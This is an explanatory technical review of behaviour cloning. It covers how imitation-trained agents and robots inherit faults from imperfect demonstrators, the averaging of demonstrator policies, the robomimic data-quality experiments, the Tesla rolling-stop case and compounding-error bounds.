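# What behaviour-cloned generalist agents inherit from flawed demonstrators

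## Behaviour cloning and the kinds of fault a demonstration can contain

Behaviour cloning trains a machine to act by teaching it to predict what a demonstrator did. The demonstrator may be a person steering a robot arm by remote control, a chess player on a website or another computer program. Engineers record the demonstrator at work, train a model to predict each action from what came before it, and then have the model carry out its own predictions. Behaviour cloning is a form of imitation learning, which the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) defines as acquiring a rule for acting by observing and imitating "proficient agents". The survey adds that the trained model is not generally meant to outdo the demonstrator.

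Few large collections of demonstrations come only from experts. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of driving data from electric vehicles, in which skill varies widely and nobody knows in advance who drives well. Robot companies record novices along with experts, and some developers add failed attempts on purpose. Whether an agent picks up the faults in such data depends heavily on what kind of faults they are.

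### States, actions and returns

A state is the situation at one moment: where the pieces stand on the board, or where the robot's arm and the cup are. In each state the agent takes an action. A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. A reward is a number that scores a single step. A trajectory is one recorded episode, with its states, its actions and (where anyone logged them) its rewards, and the return is the sum of those rewards. One can also count the return from a given step t to the end:

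R_t = r_t + r_(t+1) + … + r_T

A delivery cart at a junction can reach the loading bay in two moves by the left corridor or four by the right. For shortest-path problems like this one, *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses a reward of −1 at every step until the goal and 0 at the goal. Going left therefore has a return of −2, and going right has a return of −4. After the cart's first move down the left corridor, the remaining return is −1.

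The agent seldom has access to the whole state. A robot, for example, receives only observations from its cameras and joint sensors. A practical policy therefore works from observations, often from a long history of them.

### The behaviour-cloning loss

Training adjusts the policy so that the recorded actions become as probable as possible. For N recorded pairs of state and action, the quantity to minimise is

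L = −(1/N) Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

Each term in the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the policy assigns to the demonstrator's action. The term is 0 when that probability is 1, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01.

Suppose the cart's demonstrator reached the junction ten times and went left eight times. The policy there is a single number, p, the probability of going left, and the loss is −(0.8 ln p + 0.2 ln(1 − p)).

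| p | Loss | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | −3.0 |
| 0.80 | 0.500 | −2.4 |
| 0.95 | 0.640 | −2.1 |
| 1.00 | infinite | −2.0 |

The loss is lowest at p = 0.8, the demonstrator's own frequency. A higher p would get the cart to the bay sooner on average, but it would increase the loss by making the two recorded right turns less probable. The loss formula does not include corridor length. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) notes more generally that people have their own goals when they play chess or answer a question, while a generative model's only objective is to match the distribution of what they produced. If several demonstrators supply equal shares of the data for every state, the policy that minimises the loss is the plain average of their policies.

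The trained policy can be used in two ways. The cart can draw its action at random with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, or it can always take the more likely action, which is left. The loss is the same in both cases, but the behaviour is different.

### From sequence model to generalist agent

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, takes in a sequence of tokens and gives a probability for every possible next token. Using one as a policy requires writing behaviour as tokens. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes a scheme in which camera images become small patches, button presses become integers, and a joint torque goes into one of 1,024 bins between its lowest and highest value. Each time step consists of observation tokens, then a separator, then action tokens. The model takes in all of these during training, but the loss counts only text and the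 logged actions, so the model never has to predict the next image. For the actions, this is the behaviour-cloning loss applied token by token.

At run time, software adds the newest observation to the end of the sequence, and the model generates an action one token at a time. The software converts these tokens back into torques or button presses, which change the environment, and the loop repeats with a new observation. Each action therefore depends on everything in the model's context window, including the agent's own earlier actions.

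A generalist agent is a single such model that acts in many tasks, games or robot bodies with one set of weights. Gato, which Reed and colleagues built at DeepMind, trained on 604 tasks, from playing Atari games to stacking blocks with a real robot arm. The Multi-Game Decision Transformer (Lee, Nachum and colleagues, 2022) plays 41 Atari games and trained on play that ranged from beginner to expert. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of the same name from the company Physical Intelligence, which controls several kinds of robot and trained partly on failed episodes.

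When the recordings include rewards, a learning method can do more than copy the demonstrator. Reinforcement learning trains a policy to obtain a high return, and offline reinforcement learning does so from a fixed set of recorded trajectories, without letting the agent try things out. Pure imitation learning has no rewards to use. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) distinguishes the two approaches by whether the human expert scores the agent's behaviour, as in reinforcement learning, or provides demonstrations, as in imitation learning. From the cart's recordings, an offline method can compare −2 with −4 and choose the left corridor, whereas behaviour cloning can use only the recorded choices of eight lefts and two rights.

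In practice, behaviour cloning can differ only slightly from return conditioning, in which a user can ask the model for a high return at run time. Lee and colleagues turn their return-conditioned model into a behaviour-cloning agent just by removing the target return and the prediction of returns.

### Slips and shared errors

The mildest fault is an occasional slip by a demonstrator who knows the right action. Zhang and colleagues model this as an expert who picks an action uniformly at random with probability ρ and otherwise picks the best one. With ten legal moves and ρ = 0.3, the expert still plays the best move 73% of the time and each of the other nine 3% of the time. Chess played against the clock probably comes close to this model. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, trained a model to predict human moves and discarded those made with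 under thirty seconds left, because players so short of time may be moving at random. These slips are independent, meaning that one gives no information about the next, so the wrong actions scatter across the alternatives.

Other mistakes are concentrated in particular situations. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) studied chess positions with at most six pieces. Computers have solved all of these, so a blunder can be defined exactly as a move that worsens the result the player could have forced. Stronger players blunder less in most positions. But among the most frequent positions, Anderson and colleagues found several in which the blunder rate rose with the player's rating, and in the examples they show, the blunder gave up a forced win. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg looked for common positions in which more than 10% of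 players blundered. A neural network could identify these from the board alone with 77% accuracy, where guessing would score 50%.

Errors therefore depend on the situation as well as the person. But a 10% threshold is far below a majority, and the worst case for cloning is when the wrong action is the most common one in the data. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* that non-experts often share misconceptions, so a majority vote among them may be wrong.

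An overall error rate does not show the difference. Pan and colleagues give each demonstrator an expertise level α, the probability that a recorded state and action came from the optimal policy. Suppose two demonstrators have α = 0.7 and visit all states equally often. One errs 30% of the time in every state, so the best action is still the most common one in each state. The other is always right in 70% of the states and always wrong in the rest, so the data contain no correct action for those remaining states. The two datasets can need quite different treatment even though they have the same quality score.

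### Slow and hesitant execution

A demonstration can succeed, contain no identifiable wrong move, and still be poor. *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses robomimic, a public set of robot demonstrations that labels its human operators by experience. In one simulated task, the robot places a square nut on a rod. Operators labelled "Worse" take 1.93 times as long on average as those labelled "Better", and 13 of the 100 demonstrations from the "Worse" group exceed the benchmark's 25-second limit.

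Some faults in a demonstration come from the equipment rather than the operator. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026) describes a grasp over a delayed video link, in which the operator notices an overshoot only after it has happened, waits for the picture to catch up, and then corrects. The grasp succeeds, but the recording contains a pause and a detour. The team also timed people using a robot to pick an item off the floor and put it on a table behind the robot. The median time was 35.7 seconds when hand controllers drove every part of the robot's body, and 16.7 seconds when a headset steered the base and head and software coordinated the waist.

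Some pauses also serve a purpose. *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) reports that pauses and small movements in expert data often occur at the moments that need the most precision. Policies cloned from those data tend to stall at the same moments, so it is hard to say whether the original pause was a fault.

### Conflicting strategies and missing information

Sometimes demonstrations contain two correct actions for the same observation. For example, one operator may pass an obstacle 20 centimetres to the left and another 20 centimetres to the right. A policy that outputs a single position and trains on squared error, as many continuous controllers do, minimises its error by choosing the average, which is straight ahead into the obstacle. Ai and colleagues say that naive training on diverse robot data fails because the model averages different ways of doing the task.

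*Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning With Diffusion Models* (2025) traces such conflicts to tasks whose goals can be completed in any order and to demonstrators who reach the same goal by different paths. It also measures how consistent demonstrations are by sorting the states and the actions into ten clusters each, then calculating how often the states in one cluster are paired with that cluster's most common kind of action. A score of 1 means they always are, and random behaviour would score 0.1. A simulated picking task scores 0.63, and a task of rotating an object in a robot hand scores 0.30. The measure is crude, since a cluster may group states that call for different actions.

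Combining demonstrations from good operators can also hurt a policy's performance. Guo and colleagues compared policies trained on 40 demonstrations from one "Better" operator with policies trained on 40 from two such operators combined. The odds of success were about 1.8 times as high with a single operator. A conflict between the operators' styles is the obvious explanation, though the comparison alone does not prove it.

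Missing information produces data that look much the same. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), operators sorting objects by weight on a conveyor knew the masses beforehand, and operators pushing in a plug could look from the side. The policy had neither advantage, only its cameras and a record of commanded and executed movements. Where a hidden fact u decides the demonstrator's action, the clone learns an average over the possibilities:

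π(a | o) = Σ_u P(u | o) · π_dem(a | o, u)

Here o is the observation and π_dem is the demonstrator's policy. If the object is on the left half the time and the recorded observation does not show its position, the clone reaches with the left arm half the time. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* reports this result on a real robot. Policies chose the correct arm 50% of the time before operators included looking for the object in their demonstrations, and 100% of the time afterwards.

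The two cases need different remedies. When the demonstrated strategies conflict, an agent can settle on either one and do fine. But an agent that lacks the deciding fact will still be wrong half the time, however consistent it is.

### Luck and other goals

A bad choice can still lead to a good result, as when a chess player blunders and the opponent blunders in reply. Suppose the opponent has ten legal replies and seven of them would give the advantage back. Anderson and colleagues find that amateurs choose roughly as if each sound move were 15 times as likely as each blunder, so the chance that the opponent gives the advantage back is 7 / (3 × 15 + 7), or about 13%. This makes no difference to pure behaviour cloning, because the loss ignores how the game ended. It matters when someone uses the return to decide which trajectories to imitate, because a blunder that went unpunished then gets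 the same label as good play.

Finally, the demonstrator may be pursuing something other than the task. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg left out games with a minute or less per player because people in such games often care more about not running out of time, which loses the game, than about the quality of their moves. A quick, mediocre move can be a sensible choice for the player, but it is a poor example for an agent meant to play good chess without a clock. Greater skill would not remove this fault and might make it more consistent.

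### Three questions

Agents inherit some faults more fully than others. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* compared policies with their demonstrations and found that the policies kept about 90% of the extra path length from needless detours but only 45% of the extra jerk, the abruptness of the motion. The first question is therefore when an agent copies a fault and when training or the choice of action filters it out. The second is when the agent as a whole ends up worse or better than its demonstrators, given that the loss does not optimise for either outcome. The third is how agents that have learned from returns as well as actions change their behaviour when a user asks for a high return, and how far that change depends on whether the high returns in the data came from skill or luck.

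## When an agent copies its demonstrators' faults

The delivery cart went left 80% of the time because its demonstrator had. Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this for any number of demonstrators, and their proof puts a limit on how well a clone can do. They assume that the learner has unlimited data and can represent any policy, so the clone's faults must come from the demonstrators and not from a small dataset or a weak network.

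### The average demonstrator

Suppose k demonstrators have the policies π₁ to π_k, and each of them is equally likely to supply the recorded action in any state. The recorded actions then follow the mixture

π̄(a | s) = (1/k) Σ πᵢ(a | s)

With unlimited data, the behaviour-cloning loss in a state becomes the cross-entropy between this mixture and the trained policy π. Cross-entropy splits into two terms:

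H(π̄, π) = H(π̄) + KL(π̄ ‖ π)

The first term is the entropy of the mixture, a measure of how much the recorded actions vary. It depends only on the demonstrators, so training cannot change it. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two policies give every action the same probability and positive otherwise. The average demonstrator, π̄, is therefore the only policy that minimises the loss.

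Now take a task that lasts a single step, where action a in state s earns the reward r(s, a). A policy's expected reward is the sum of its action probabilities times their rewards. If one averages the probabilities, one averages the rewards too:

R(π̄) = (1/k) Σ R(πᵢ) ≤ max R(πᵢ)

According to Zhang and colleagues' Proposition 1, an agent that samples from the cloned policy cannot do better than the best demonstrator or worse than the worst. It equals the best only when all the demonstrators are equally good. These limits apply when the agent samples actions using the predicted probabilities unchanged. An agent that favours the most likely action can sometimes outperform the best demonstrator.

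For example, Ann and Ben teach a robot to sort rubbish into two bins. Half of the objects are glass and half are plastic, and putting an object in the right bin earns a reward of 1. Ann is better at sorting glass and Ben is better at sorting plastic.

| | Correct on glass | Correct on plastic | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Ben | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Clone, equal shares of each material | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
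| Clone, each records 90% of their stronger material | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Clone, each records 90% of their weaker material | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

With equal shares, the clone's performance falls between those of its teachers, as Proposition 1 requires. In the last two rows, Ann and Ben have the same skills as before and still record half of the data each, but they divide the work differently. One of the resulting clones performs better than both of them, and the other performs worse than either.

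Proposition 1 depends heavily on the assumption that every demonstrator is equally likely in every state. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a clone might outdo its best demonstrator if the mixture gave more weight to some demonstrators in some states, but they leave the analysis to future work. Large datasets rarely satisfy the assumption. Strong chess players reach positions that beginners hardly ever see, and a company may well give its difficult tasks to its most experienced operators. Proposition 1 is therefore best read as describing the states that good and bad demonstrators both reach.

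### Switching strategies partway

Over many steps, a clone can do worse than all of its demonstrators, even when the equal-shares assumption holds. For example, a cart might start in the middle of a corridor, five steps from the exit at either end. One demonstrator always drives to the left exit and the other to the right. Both take five steps, the fewest possible.

If the data contain both demonstrators equally often at every point in the corridor, the clone moves left or right with probability 0.5 at every step. This is a random walk, and it takes 5 × 5 = 25 steps on average to reach an exit. At −1 per step, the clone's average return is −25, against −5 for each demonstrator, because it keeps switching between two good plans.

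The problem nearly disappears if every recording starts in the middle. All the recorded steps in the left half then come from the demonstrator who was heading left, so a clone that first moves left will keep going left. Giving the policy its own previous moves as input works equally well, because it can learn from the recordings that a step left is always followed by another step left.

When the policy has no record of its earlier choice, the result can be worse than delay. Suppose one cook always salts the soup before it boils and another always salts it afterwards. A clone that cannot tell whether the soup is already salted will add salt with probability 0.5 before the boil and again with probability 0.5 afterwards. It will salt a quarter of its soups twice and leave another quarter unsalted, though neither cook ever did either.

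Many robot policies predict a short run of actions at once, called an action chunk, and carry out several of them before predicting again. The policy therefore has fewer chances to switch.

### Averaging two good actions

Robots add a difficulty because their actions are usually continuous quantities such as positions and speeds. In the earlier example, two operators pass an obstacle 20 centimetres to either side, and a policy trained on squared error steers between their routes. Driving straight ahead gives a squared error of 20² = 400 on every recording. Always passing on one side gives 0 on half of the recordings and 40² = 1,600 on the other half, an average of 800. Training therefore favours the policy that hits the obstacle over either safe route.

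Proposition 1 does not cover this case because it assumes that the policy can represent the mixture of demonstrators. The mixture here has two peaks, one on each side of the obstacle. Training on squared error amounts to fitting a bell curve of fixed width, which has only one peak, and the best fit puts that peak in the middle. Proposition 1 is about the average of the demonstrators' probabilities, but the policy here learns the average of their actions, which is an action neither operator ever took.

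A Gaussian-mixture policy outputs several bell curves at once, each with its own centre, width and weight:

π(a | o) = Σ_j w_j · N(a; μ_j, σ_j²)

Suppose each operator's path varies with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres. A single curve with an adjustable width fits the data best when it is centred on the obstacle with a standard deviation of about 20 centimetres, giving a loss of 4.4. Two curves, one centred on each route, reduce the loss to 2.8 and put almost no probability on the obstacle, so training favours keeping the routes separate. However, designers must choose the number of curves in advance, and one curve can still end up covering several similar strategies. Models such as Gato, which divide each joint's range into bins, can also represent two peaks because each bin has its own probability.

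Diffusion policies do not need a fixed number of peaks. During training, a network learns to estimate the random noise added to a recorded action, given the noisy action and the observation. At run time, the policy starts from pure noise and gradually removes it until an action is left. Flow policies are similar, but their network predicts how fast and in what direction to move the noisy action. In both, different starting noise leads to different strategies.

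Both kinds of network normally train on squared error, so they also average recorded actions, but only those that could have produced the noisy action at hand. Suppose the noisy action is an equal blend of a recorded action and noise with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, and the blend comes out 5 centimetres to the right. The odds are then about 55 to 1 that the recorded action passed on the right. Weighted by those odds, the average of the possible recorded actions is 19 centimetres to the right, well clear of the obstacle.

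These methods remove a fault that the simple policy added, but not faults that were already in the recordings. If the demonstrator clips the obstacle in one recording out of ten, an accurate diffusion policy will clip it about one time in ten.

### How much a poor demonstration is worth

Guo and colleagues measured the harm done by inherited faults. In Robomimic, six operators each recorded 50 demonstrations per task. Two operators are labelled "Better", two "Okay" and two "Worse". Guo and colleagues used the Better and Worse pairs, giving 100 demonstrations per group on each of two simulated tasks. These were Square, the task with the nut and the rod, and Can, in which the robot moves a can from a large bin to a smaller one.

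Researchers usually train policies on equal amounts of data from each group and compare the policies' success rates. Guo and colleagues instead calculated how many Worse demonstrations it takes to match one Better demonstration, a ratio they call the data multiple.

To estimate how many times as many Worse demonstrations as Better ones a policy needs to reach the same success rate, the researchers trained 768 policies on Square and 216 on Can, with between 10 and 100 demonstrations and different shares of Worse data. They ran each policy from the same 100 starting positions for up to 200 seconds and recorded when it first succeeded, so they could score the same runs under any shorter time limit. They then plotted the log-odds of success, ln(p / (1 − p)), against the natural logarithm of the number of demonstrations and fitted parallel lines for the different kinds of dataset. The horizontal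 distance between two lines is the logarithm of the multiple. In one set of training runs, the Worse line lay 0.73 to the right of the Better line, so a policy needed e^0.73, or about 2.07, times as many Worse demonstrations to match the success rate.

| Task | Multiple at 25 seconds | Multiple at 100 seconds | Share of the gap removed (log scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 1.55 | 1.11 | 75% |
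| Can | 1.88 | 1.61 | 24% |

It takes about 62 Worse demonstrations to match 40 Better ones, a multiple of 1.55. Most of this difference on Square arises because policies trained on Worse data finish the task too late. With 100 demonstrations, these policies succeeded in 35% of episodes within robomimic's 25-second limit and 52% within 100 seconds. For policies trained on Better data, the extra time raised success only from 55% to 57%.

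The cloned policies were slow in much the same way as their demonstrators. Guo and colleagues timed the robot from grasp to placement in successes where it grasped the nut only once. Worse-trained policies took 1.95 times as long as Better-trained ones, and the Worse operators took 1.74 times as long as the Better operators in their own demonstrations. Pauses accounted for only a small part of the difference between the demonstrations. When they cut the nearly motionless steps from the Square demonstrations, the Worse recordings were still 1.81 times as long as the Better ones, down from 1.93.

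The policies also picked up their operators' fumbling. The two Worse operators grasped the nut more than once in 20% and 18% of their demonstrations, and each Better operator did so in 2%. Policies trained on 100 demonstrations did so in 27% of episodes if they learned from Worse operators and 9% if they learned from Better ones. Both sets of policies regrasped more often than their operators, though the policy figures include failed episodes, which probably raises them.

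A generous time limit makes slow policies look better. But when Guo and colleagues allowed 100 seconds on the Square task, policies trained on the Worse demonstrations still achieved 26% fewer successes per unit of running time.

In the Can task, by contrast, the multiple was still 1.58 at 200 seconds, so most of the deficit comes from something other than slowness. The label "Worse" evidently covers different faults in different tasks, and a policy may need more time to overcome some and better data to overcome others.

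Guo and colleagues repeated the Square comparison with a diffusion policy. Its multiple also shrank by a factor of about 1.5 between 25 and 100 seconds. One would expect this if the slowness is in the data, since a policy that represents the recorded actions more accurately should also reproduce their timing.

More data may even widen the gap. On Square at 25 seconds, extra demonstrations raised success more slowly in the datasets that contained Worse data. From this, Guo and colleagues estimate that the multiple would grow by 31% between 12 and 100 demonstrations. The estimate is imprecise, with an interval from 5% to 68%, but its direction fits the theory that a clone with more data imitates its demonstrator more closely, including the demonstrator's slowness.

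### The cost of pooling operators

If each demonstration kept the value it has among others from its own group, one could work out the value of a mixed dataset in advance. On Square at 25 seconds, a Worse demonstration is worth 1/1.55 of a Better one. For a set with half of each, the predicted multiple k follows from

1/k = 0.5 + 0.5/1.55 = 0.82

so k is 1.22. In fact the mixed set needed 13% more demonstrations than this prediction. The interval across training runs was 6% to 21%. Unlike the gap between the groups, this extra cost hardly changed with the time limit, staying between 13% and 14% from 20 seconds to 200. On Can it was 9%.

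The oddest result is on Square with 100 demonstrations and a 100-second limit, where policies trained on half Better and half Worse demonstrations succeeded in 47% of episodes and policies trained only on Worse ones succeeded in 52%. The difference is not large (the interval runs from 1 to 9 percentage points), and it is absent with 24 demonstrations, where the two kinds of policy had 246 and 245 successes. But under the additive prediction, the mixed set should never do worse, because Better demonstrations are worth at least as much as the Worse ones they replace.

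One possible explanation is the way Robomimic's training software samples data. It draws short sequences at random from all the recorded steps, so long demonstrations come up more often than short ones. Worse demonstrations are long, so they supplied 66% of the training sequences in a set where they made up half of the demonstrations.

Guo and colleagues tested whether pooling hurts because long recordings are oversampled. They trained 576 policies, half with the usual sampler and half with an even sampler, which picks a demonstration uniformly at random and then a starting point within it. The extra penalty at 25 seconds was 15% with the usual sampler and 14% with the even one, so oversampling does not explain the penalty from pooling. It also could not explain the 47% result, because changing the weights of the two groups can only move the prediction to somewhere between all-Better and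 all-Worse, and the mixed set fell below both.

The remaining explanation is some kind of conflict between operators, which can arise even when their skill does not differ. Combining demonstrations from the two Better operators also lowered the odds of success. At 40 demonstrations, an agent trained on that pair needed about 40% more data than the operators' separate results predicted, compared with about 21% more for the two Worse operators and 51% more for all four.

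One possible explanation is that the operators worked at different speeds. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work in which such differences produced different action chunks for the same input and destabilised training, and they consider their own result consistent with it. Another possible explanation is that the policy switches between fast and slow operators' behaviour partway through a task. The policy has a memory, but they reset it every 10 steps, or half a second of robot time. After each reset, the policy has only the current positions of the arm and the object, which may not indicate whether it had been moving like a fast operator or a slow one. The experiments do not test this second explanation, which remains a conjecture. The policies also received no labels for the operator or the quality of a recording, of the sort that Ai and colleagues gave π0.7.

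Worse demonstrations can still be useful. In all four cases that Guo and colleagues checked, ranging from 12 to 40 Better demonstrations, adding an equal number of Worse ones raised the success rate. The mixed set does badly only compared with other sets of the same size. A team that already has Worse demonstrations should probably use them.

On Square at 25 seconds, matching one Better demonstration takes 1.55 Worse ones, and each takes 1.93 times as long to record, so the total recording time is about three times as much. Hiring the Worse operators to record new demonstrations would therefore save money only if they earned less than a third of the Better operators' hourly pay. For a team that already has 40 Better demonstrations and wants to add 40 Worse ones, the threshold drops to about a quarter, because pooling the two sets makes each added demonstration less useful.

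These figures come from four people and two simulated tasks, and the intervals reflect variation between training runs. Four other operators could produce quite different multiples.

### A fault that most drivers share

Robomimic's operators had different habits, so one person's good demonstrations diluted another's bad ones. When almost every demonstrator has the same fault, there are few good demonstrations to dilute it. For example, many drivers only slow down at stop signs, although the law requires a full stop.

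In August 2023 Elon Musk livestreamed a drive in a Tesla running version 12 of the company's Full Self-Driving software, which was not yet public. Musk said that the system learned from videos of human driving and had no line of code to make it stop at a stop sign. At one stop sign, the car slowed, crossed the painted marker and continued without stopping (Kothari, 2023, *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive*). Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team and was in the car, said that according to Tesla's data only 0.5% of people actually stop.

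A rolling stop alone is poor evidence of imitation, because Tesla once programmed its cars to make rolling stops. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), a software release of October 2020 introduced a "rolling stop" function, which the company decided to disable in January 2022 after meetings with the US road safety regulator. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality* explains that the function let cars pass through all-way stops without halting under certain conditions. According to Musk, version 12 had no such rule to disable. The evidence that version 12 learned the fault consists of his account, Elluswamy's figure and one stop sign in a video. That explanation is plausible, but nobody has published a test that compares the system's stopping rate with its training data.

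If Elluswamy's figure also holds for the training recordings, the theory predicts that a clone that samples its actions from the average driver's behaviour would make a full stop once in 200 times. A clone that always takes the most likely action would never make one, because the method that removes occasional mistakes would also remove the rare full stops.

Selecting good drivers is also difficult. *From Elon Musk, the book* (Greenspun, 2023) quotes Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, in which a Tesla engineer named Shroff explains that the system would not become merely an average driver because "we only use data from humans when they handled a situation well". Human labellers assessed the recordings, but a labeller who considers a slow, careful rolling stop good driving will accept it. Rejecting every rolling stop would mean discarding 199 out of 200 recordings.

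More recordings of ordinary driving would not teach the network to stop fully at stop signs, because they would only give it a more exact estimate of how seldom people do so. To collect 1,000 full stops, Tesla would have to search about 200,000 recordings. According to Musk, the company trained the system artificially to obey stop signs because regulators insisted on it. Later in the same drive, the car began to move through a red light after the left-turn arrow went green, and Musk had to intervene. Vice reports that his solution was to feed the network more video of traffic lights. That is a reasonable response to a situation the network has not learned well, because most drivers in those videos wait for the right light.

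## When an agent does worse than its demonstrators

Clones also make mistakes of their own, as Tesla's network probably did at the red light. The theory in the previous section assumed unlimited data and a learner that can represent any policy. With a finite dataset, a clone sometimes picks an action its demonstrator would not have, and that action can lead to a situation the recordings do not contain.

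### How errors compound

Suppose a demonstrator drives the delivery cart down the middle of a narrow corridor and never drifts. While the clone stays on that path, it picks a wrong action with probability ε at each step. Once it leaves the path, nothing in its training determines what it does next. In the worst case, it never returns to the path and every remaining step incurs a loss of 1.

The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is at most ε, and the mistake then spoils the remaining T − t + 1 steps of a T-step trip. Adding this up over all the steps gives

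extra cost ≤ ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

A longer trip gives the clone more chances to go wrong and makes an early mistake more expensive, so the cost grows with the square of T. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a general version:

J(π) ≤ J(π_dem) + εT²

J is the expected total cost when each step costs between 0 and 1, and ε is the clone's average error rate over the states the demonstrator visits. The bound is about twice the sum above because the errors may all fall at the start. A clone that errs only on the first step, with probability εT, has the same average error rate but loses all T steps whenever it errs.

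With ε = 0.001, the corridor gives these figures:

| Steps in the trip | Average cost if the clone never recovers | Upper bound, εT² | Average cost if each mistake spoils one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 200 | 18.8 | 40 | 0.2 |
| 400 | 70.5 | 160 | 0.4 |

A clone that is right 99.9% of the time can therefore lose more than a sixth of a 400-step trip. This loss adds to the demonstrator's own, so a poor driver's clone may have both the driver's faults and compounding errors of its own.

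### Corrective labels

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. Engineers first train a clone on ordinary demonstrations. They let the clone drive, record the states it gets into, and ask the demonstrator for the right action in each one. They add these answers to the dataset, retrain on everything, and repeat. Finally, they keep the policy that did best in validation. If the cart drifts towards a wall in one round, the next dataset contains that position with the label "steer back".

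The error rate ε now refers to the states that the clone itself visits, and the bound becomes

J(π) ≤ J(π_dem) + uεT

Here u is the most steps that one wrong action can lose if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If u is 3, a 400-step trip with ε = 0.001 loses at most 1.2 steps on average instead of 70. But if the cart can fall down a staircase, one wrong action may lose the whole trip, so u is as large as T and the quadratic growth returns.

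DAgger needs a demonstrator available throughout training, so it cannot improve a clone trained only on existing recordings. It also does not correct the demonstrator's faults. For example, a driver who rolls through stop signs would presumably label rolling through as the correct action when the clone approaches one.

### What flawless demonstrations leave out

The behaviour-cloning loss covers only recorded states. If the demonstrator keeps a cart exactly centred for 1,000 steps, every possible reaction to being off-centre has the same loss. The clone's behaviour there depends on how its network happens to generalise.

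A sloppier demonstrator can produce a better clone. Suppose a sloppy demonstrator drifts on 5% of the steps that start in the centre and always steers back on the next step, and its clone learns both habits. Suppose also that every clone makes mistakes of its own on 0.1% of steps. If the flawless demonstrator's clone never steers back, it spends an average of 368 steps out of 1,000 off-centre, compared with about 49 for the sloppy demonstrator's clone.

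In the sloppy data, only the steering back after a drift is useful. DAgger collects just these corrections from the demonstrator, because the clone makes the mistakes. Engineers could get a similar effect by nudging the cart at random while a person drives and recording only the person's steering. In existing robot data, a second grasp after a missed first one is also a recovery, and a team that discards the whole episode because of the miss loses that recovery too.

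### When long tasks need not be harder

The quadratic bound takes the error rate as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, asked instead how well a clone performs after training on n demonstrations. For a demonstrator who always takes the same action in the same state, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

lost reward ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

R is the largest total reward that an episode can earn, and |Π| is the number of policies that the model can represent, assumed to be finite for simplicity. The length of the task, T, does not appear directly. If every step can earn up to 1, R equals T and the loss grows in proportion to T, not T².

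The result holds only if training uses the logarithmic loss from the first section, the model can represent the demonstrator's policy, and the policies for different steps share their parameters. A transformer that uses the same weights at every step meets the last condition. With a separate policy for each step, log |Π| grows with T, the quadratic growth returns, and DAgger can help again. For models with shared parameters, Foster and colleagues show that even querying the demonstrator during training cannot improve on their rate in general.

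The older bound can greatly overestimate the number of steps lost when mistakes are concentrated in a few episodes. Suppose one episode in 100 starts in an unfamiliar corridor, where the clone gets all 100 steps wrong, and it makes no mistakes elsewhere. Its error rate is 0.01, so the bound εT² is 100 steps per episode, but the clone loses only one step per episode on average. Summed over an episode, the logarithmic loss is the negative log-probability of the whole action sequence, so training controls how often an episode contains any departure from the demonstrator. When mistakes are spread across episodes, keeping that frequency low requires a very low error rate per step.

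Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider. The clone's shortfall did not grow noticeably with longer episodes. It did grow in a task of closing brackets in the right order, but there longer sequences also needed a more complex network to represent the demonstrator. The demonstrators were themselves neural networks, and each clone had the same architecture as its demonstrator. This guaranteed that the clone could represent the demonstrator's policy, which may not be true when the demonstrators are human.

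Random slips make cloning slower. For a noisy demonstrator, the main term of the bound is proportional to

√(σ² · log(|Π|/δ) / n)

where σ² measures how much the demonstrator's own random choices change the expected reward. Halving the loss now takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. In the worst case, with a reward at every step, the number of demonstrations needed for a given accuracy grows as T². If no single choice changes the expected outcome by more than a fixed amount, the number grows only in proportion to T. Harmless slips therefore cost little extra data, while slips that sometimes ruin an episode cost a lot. Either way, the bound compares the clone with the noisy demonstrator, whose slips the clone is still learning to reproduce.

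A pool of demonstrators may break the assumption that the model can represent the data. For example, a policy that receives only the current state cannot represent both of the drivers who headed for opposite exits. The length penalty can then return. If even the best available policy disagrees with the demonstrator on some share of steps, classification-based cloning can lose up to that share multiplied by R and T.

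### Why continuous actions are different

A clone can match a button press exactly, but not a steering angle. If the demonstrator steers at 10 degrees and the clone at 10.01, the error is tiny, but it still counts as a mistake when only exact matches are correct. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a clone can be wrong at every step by this measure even as the average distance between the two angles shrinks towards zero. The guarantees for consistent demonstrators rely on exact matches, so they do not apply to continuous actions such as steering.

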